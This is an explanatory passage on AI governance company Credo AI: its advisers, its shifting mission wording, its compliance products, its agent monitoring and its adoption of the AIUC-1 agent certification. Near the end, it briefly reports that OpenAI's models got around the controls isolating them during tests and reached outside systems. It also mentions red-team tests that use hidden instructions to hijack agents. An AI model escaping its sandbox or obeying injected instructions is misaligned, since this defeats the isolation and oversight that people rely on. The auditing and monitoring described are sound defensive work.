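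The Org lists Eddan Katz as a policy adviser at Credo AI from July 2021, straight after almost four years at the World Economic Forum, where he connected AI projects across its network of governments, companies and civil-society groups. His title could be that of an employee or an outside consultant, and The Org does not specify which he was.

Evi Fuelle, by contrast, was an employee. *Evi Fuelle*, an OECD biography, lists her as the company's global policy director, responsible for its policy positions and for turning what it learns about policy into product features. She advised the EU's delegation in Washington on digital policy from 2019 to 2022, while the EU was negotiating its AI Act. Before that, she spent four years at the Information Technology Industry Council, a trade association for technology companies.

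Credo AI does not appear to have published a full list of its advisers or directors, and its *About us* page had neither in September 2026. Sakoda is the only board member named in the funding announcements. Lead investors often take a board seat, but the announcements don't mention one for Sands Capital.

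## How the company has stated its mission, 2020 to 2026

In September 2026, Credo AI's *About us* page said the company's mission was to "ensure that AI is always in service of humanity". Singh had used nearly the same words six years earlier. The company's offer to its customers has changed more, from helping them build ethical AI to helping them adopt AI with trust.

Credo AI's purpose may have stayed the same while its offer moved from ethics to responsibility and compliance, and then to trust and faster adoption. Readers can test that reading against the dated statements below. Many come from the company's boilerplate, the standard paragraph describing it at the end of its press releases. Others come from Singh's statements to Congress, including *Prepared Testimony of Navrina Singh* (Singh, 2022), and from an announcement with an Abu Dhabi technology group, *G42 Joins Forces with Credo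 AI To Advance Responsible AI Adoption* (2026).

| Date | Source | Wording | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2020 | Singh's post for Mozilla | "Technology should always be in service of humanity" | Purpose |
| June 2020 | Mozilla Foundation | "focused on auditing and governing Machine Learning" | Offer |
| September 2021 | Credo AI, comments to NIST | "build AI with the highest ethical standards" | Offer |
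| October 2021 | Launch announcement, AIwire | "help organizations build AI aligned with human values" | Offer |
| January 2022 | Singh, manifesto | "to put algorithms in service of humanity" | Purpose |
| May 2022 | Credo AI, funding release | "deliver Responsible AI (RAI) at scale" | Offer |
| September 2022 | Singh, House testimony | "enable organizations to deliver Responsible AI (RAI) at scale" | Offer |
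| May 2023 | Credo AI, product release | "deliver and embed artificial intelligence responsibly" | Offer |
| November 2023 | Singh, Senate statement | "responsibly build, adopt, procure and use AI at scale" | Offer |
| July 2024 | Credo AI, funding release | "ensure AI is always in service to humanity" | Purpose |
| July 2024 | Credo AI, same release | "responsibly build, adopt, procure, and use AI at scale" | Offer |
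| August 2025 | Credo AI, boilerplate | "adopt and scale AI with trust" | Offer |
| February 2026 | G42 and Credo AI, boilerplate | "with confidence, control, and accountability" | Offer |
| April 2026 | Credo AI, boilerplate | "discover, govern, and monitor AI" | Offer |
| September 2026 | Credo AI, *About us* | "ensure that AI is always in service of humanity" | Purpose |

### The statement of purpose

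The purpose has hardly changed. Singh applied the phrase "in service of humanity" to technology in 2020 and to algorithms in the manifesto. By May 2022 she was applying it to AI, in a quotation in the company's Series A announcement (Credo AI, 2022).

In 2020 Singh described service to humanity as an ethos that had guided her own life and work. The company's stated missions in 2021 concerned ethical standards and human values, although at the launch Singh also spoke of "serving humanity responsibly through AI". By July 2024 Credo AI was calling service to humanity its mission.

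Credo AI's website dates the manifesto 3 January 2022, almost two years after the company incorporated and about eleven weeks after its public launch, although the text reads like a founding document. No earlier posting is known. Several of the manifesto's sentences reappear almost word for word on the company's 2026 *About us* page, including "Making good on AI's profound potential requires profound integrity".

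### The offer to customers

The company's descriptions of what it offered changed in a less clear pattern. It was already citing compliance, trust and speed by its launch. In September 2021 Credo AI told NIST that it promoted "trustworthy, fair, compliant, and auditable" AI, and a month later it promised customers that they could deploy systems "faster and with greater confidence". The manifesto cited "delays costing tens of millions of dollars" as a problem. The Mozilla Foundation's 2020 description, which predates all of these, uses no ethical vocabulary.

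Singh also continued to refer to ethics after the period supposedly associated with that term. Her September 2022 testimony was mostly about Responsible AI, but she ended it by returning to "the highest ethical standards".

Testimony, manifestos and sales pages are different kinds of writing, so the boilerplate paragraphs make a fairer comparison. The next table shows which ideas each paragraph mentions.

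| Boilerplate | Fairness | Ethics | Responsibility | Compliance or regulation | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2021 | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| May 2022 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| May and October 2023 | No | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| March and July 2024 | No | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| August 2025 | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| February 2026 | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| April 2026 | No | No | No | Yes | No |

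Credo AI replaced responsibility with trust, returning to a theme from 2021. Fairness disappeared after 2022, though "fair" is still in the vision statement on the *About us* page. Compliance appears in every version. Credo AI doesn't promise speed in any of these paragraphs, but it does in the main text of its releases, in quotations from Singh and on its sales pages. In the April 2026 version, the company dropped the language of values and described what the software does.

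In 2021 Credo AI said it wanted to help organisations "build" AI. By late 2023 its mission statement had added "adopt", "procure" and "use", and in 2025 it used only "adopt" and "scale". The typical customer it described had changed from a maker of AI to a buyer. A buyer has little control over how someone else trained a model, so help with choosing and supervising it is more useful than help with building it ethically. Credo AI's research lead described the same customers in *Credo AI is hiring for AI Gov researcher and more* (Eisenberg), calling application developers and companies that use other firms' AI the company's "bread and butter". The recruitment post probably dates from 2023, since it mentions recent remarks by Senator Chuck Schumer on "safe innovation".

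### Regulation and Singh's advisory roles

Credo AI began to write about compliance before new AI laws could have been the reason. In 2021, it told NIST that there were few regulatory standards for AI, but that companies were already struggling to apply older laws on banking and employment discrimination.

The next spring, the Department of Commerce named Singh one of the first 27 members of the National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee, which advises the president. In *Credo AI's Founder and CEO Navrina Singh Appointed* (Singh, 2022), she wrote that her career and company were about AI changing the world "ethically and responsibly". A month later, Credo AI added "Responsible AI" to the standard company description in its press releases. It mentioned the appointment in the same release but did not connect it to the new wording, so only the timing links them.

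She also joined an expert group on AI risk and accountability at the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. Lance Glinn, who interviewed her in 2025 for the podcast *Inside the ICE House*, said the UN secretary-general had appointed her in March 2024 to help shape global guidance on AI. Singh told him that five years earlier she had not understood policymaking, regulation or standards as well as she should have, and had worked hard to learn from the people involved. This could explain some of the mission's later emphasis on rules, though she was not discussing the mission.

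Credo AI also used the appointments to sell itself, listing them on an undated page written during Joe Biden's presidency to support its claim to be "deeply integrated into the global policy and standards ecosystem".

In October 2023, while the EU was still negotiating its AI Act, Credo AI released a policy pack based on the expected requirements. Customers could register an AI system, see its likely risk category and receive a "readiness score" with a list of gaps to close. In March 2024, the week the European Parliament voted on the Act, Credo AI (2024) announced features "in response" to the Act, including workflows modelled on its articles on risk management and quality management.

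In that release, the company also called its product a GRC platform, although Singh had earlier distinguished it from that older family of software. By 2026 it had moved away from the label again. Its home page contrasted Credo AI with GRC tools to which other companies had added AI features, and called the company "The Trust Layer for Enterprise AI". The Act clearly shaped what the company built and how it described the product in 2024, but it did not change the mission sentence, because Singh had already used the same formula in the Senate the previous November.

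### Generative AI

Generative AI, which produces text, images or code, gave Credo AI's customers a different worry, because their employees were now pasting company data into tools like ChatGPT. In May 2023 Credo AI released GenAI Guardrails, a set of controls against leaked data, harmful content, insecure code and copyright infringement. It included a "sandbox" around a language model where staff could experiment safely, and it helped managers find uses with a high return on investment.

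The company said it was responding to customer demand. It wrote that many firms wanted generative AI but had taken a "wait, review and test" approach, and were asking for controls at the point of use. Singh argued that the winners would be those that adopted the technology "with speed and safety in equal measure, not speed alone".

Much of this software protects the customer from its own use of AI, which might, for example, leak a trade secret. Singh's 2022 examples were about harm to people outside the customer's company, such as a woman with an unfairly low credit limit. Credo AI kept referring to such people in its public statements, and in July 2024 it still claimed a "relentless focus on advocating for humans where AI algorithms are used".

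### "Eradicate the word responsible"

In 2025, Glinn asked Singh how she kept to the mission when ethics and innovation could seem to conflict. Singh replied that one of her goals was "to actually eradicate the word responsible", a word her company has often used, because responsibility and accountability "should actually just be weaved into how we are building artificial ...".

She objected only to the label "responsible AI", which suggests that it is a special kind of AI and that ordinary AI can do without responsibility. She then defined trust as a procedure in which people agree on what a system is for and what to measure, gather evidence, and test the system against laws, standards and the company's own values.

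The idea that responsible AI is more than an ethical choice had appeared earlier. Eisenberg had written that the company wanted to move responsible AI "from an 'ethical' choice to an obvious one". In her 2022 testimony, Singh had said that trustworthy AI was "not just about 'doing the right thing'" but about systems that work better. But "responsible" was still part of the product's name at that time, since her testimony put a trademark sign after "Responsible AI Governance Platform".

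The August 2025 boilerplate, which Credo AI (2025) attached to the news that *TIME* had put Singh on its list of influential people in AI, omits the word "responsible". The interview took place after May 2025, but its exact date is unclear, so either could have come first. Credo AI has used the word elsewhere. Its undated listing on Microsoft's marketplace, *Enterprise AI Governance*, has almost the same paragraph but promises to help customers "scale AI responsibly". The headline of the February 2026 announcement with G42 includes "Responsible AI". G42 calls itself a "Responsible AI champion" and may have wanted the phrase there, but Singh herself is quoted on turning "responsible adoption into genuine competitive advantage".

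### AI agents and the AIUC-1 standard

In August 2025, Credo AI added AI agents to its boilerplate with the phrase "from Generative to Agentic". An agent carries out a task over many steps, often using other software, and may not ask a person to approve each step. Tests before launch can cover only some of what it might do. In the G42 announcement, Singh argued that governance matters more when AI makes autonomous decisions, and that the companies that govern it best will deploy it "furthest and fastest".

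The product changed accordingly. In 2026 Credo AI described oversight at four levels: single models, single agents, whole applications and networks of interacting agents. While an agent is working, Credo AI's software checks the records of the agent's steps, called traces, for broken rules, unsafe behaviour or a gradual change in conduct, and can refer a case to a person. One tool for this, Agent Governor, was still a "research preview" in September 2026.

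On 22 September 2026 Credo AI announced that it was adding AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents, to its platform. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a venture-backed start-up, launched the standard in 2025. AIUC-1 has more than 50 controls, covering safety, security, reliability, accountability, data and privacy, and effects on society.

An organisation seeking certification first chooses which agents to have assessed. According to the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, organisations with several agents typically start with the riskiest, and the process usually takes four to eight weeks. AIUC's staff look for gaps and help the client fix them. Schellman, the first auditing firm accredited for the standard, says AIUC then attacks the system with realistic threats, such as hidden instructions meant to hijack the agent or attempts to make it leak data. Finally, an auditor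 reviews the evidence and decides whether the agent conforms. Schellman assesses clients but does not advise them. AIUC repeats the technical tests every quarter between annual audits.

AIUC-1 partly solves the problem of customers assessing their own work, because an outside organisation writes the controls and a separate firm judges the result. Credo AI has a smaller role. It promised "a stronger path to independent audit", which presumably means that customers can use its software to track the controls and collect the evidence. An auditor must still examine a customer's agents before the customer can receive a certificate.

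The independence also has limits. AIUC writes the standard, helps clients meet it and runs the technical tests, and it benefits commercially if more companies seek certificates. The auditor is separate, but part of its evidence comes from AIUC. Anyone relying on a certificate also needs to know which agents it covers. Four weeks after Credo AI's announcement, the standard gained a stronger connection to the auditing profession when the main US accountants' body joined AIUC in offering an assurance certification for AI systems and agents (Bramwell, 2026, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*).

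Credo AI cited two events as context for adopting the standard. In August, OpenAI had disclosed that its models got around the controls isolating them from the internet during internal cybersecurity tests and reached systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Weeks later, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for safeguards to keep pace with more capable systems. Both events concern the developers of the most advanced models. They are good reasons for outside checks on agents in general, but certifying a bank's customer-service agent would not have kept OpenAI's models inside their test environment.

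### Commercial repositioning or the same aim in new words

The timing suggests that Credo AI changed its language for commercial reasons. It adopted the language of GRC in the week of the EU vote, wrote about generative AI when its customers were anxious about it, and turned to agents as companies began to deploy them. Its sales language has also become bolder. The company promised to turn governance "from a speed bump into a superpower" in *The AI Trust Summit 2026*, the page for its October 2026 conference.

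Credo AI's home page advertises "10x Faster Compliance" and supports the claim with a customer's estimate that the software was at least ten times as fast as working by hand towards compliance with the AI Act. The page attributes the estimate to a data scientist at AdeptID, but it also attributes to that person a quotation that it credits elsewhere to Mastercard's chief data officer. It gives no method for measuring the speed.

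Singh has also restated the company's original aim in the terms current at the time. In 2022 she told Congress that she had founded it with "one key goal", to deliver Responsible AI at scale, although the company had described its mission differently in 2021. In 2025 she told Glinn that the founding vision had been an "infrastructure of trust". The two aims overlap, and founders often revise their history in this way, but the changes make her later accounts poor evidence of what the company set out to do in 2020.

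Eisenberg's recruitment post is the best evidence for the other reading, because he was explaining the strategy to people who worried about catastrophic risks from AI and had no reason to care about a customer's profits. He argued that practical tools would make governance spread faster and show policymakers that they could demand more, and that companies buying AI would press its developers for safer and more transparent models. On this account, the company appeals to customers' interests in order to achieve its original goal. But Eisenberg was trying to recruit his readers, so he too had an incentive to choose reasons they would like.

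The two readings are compatible. Credo AI was promising faster deployment on the day it launched, which is evidence against a simple shift from ethics to commerce. Fairness, at least, also remained part of the product after the word disappeared from the company's boilerplate. Credo AI's 2026 home page still lists bias first among the risks that the software assesses, and in April 2026 the company named bias and patient safety among the risks it would help hospitals control.
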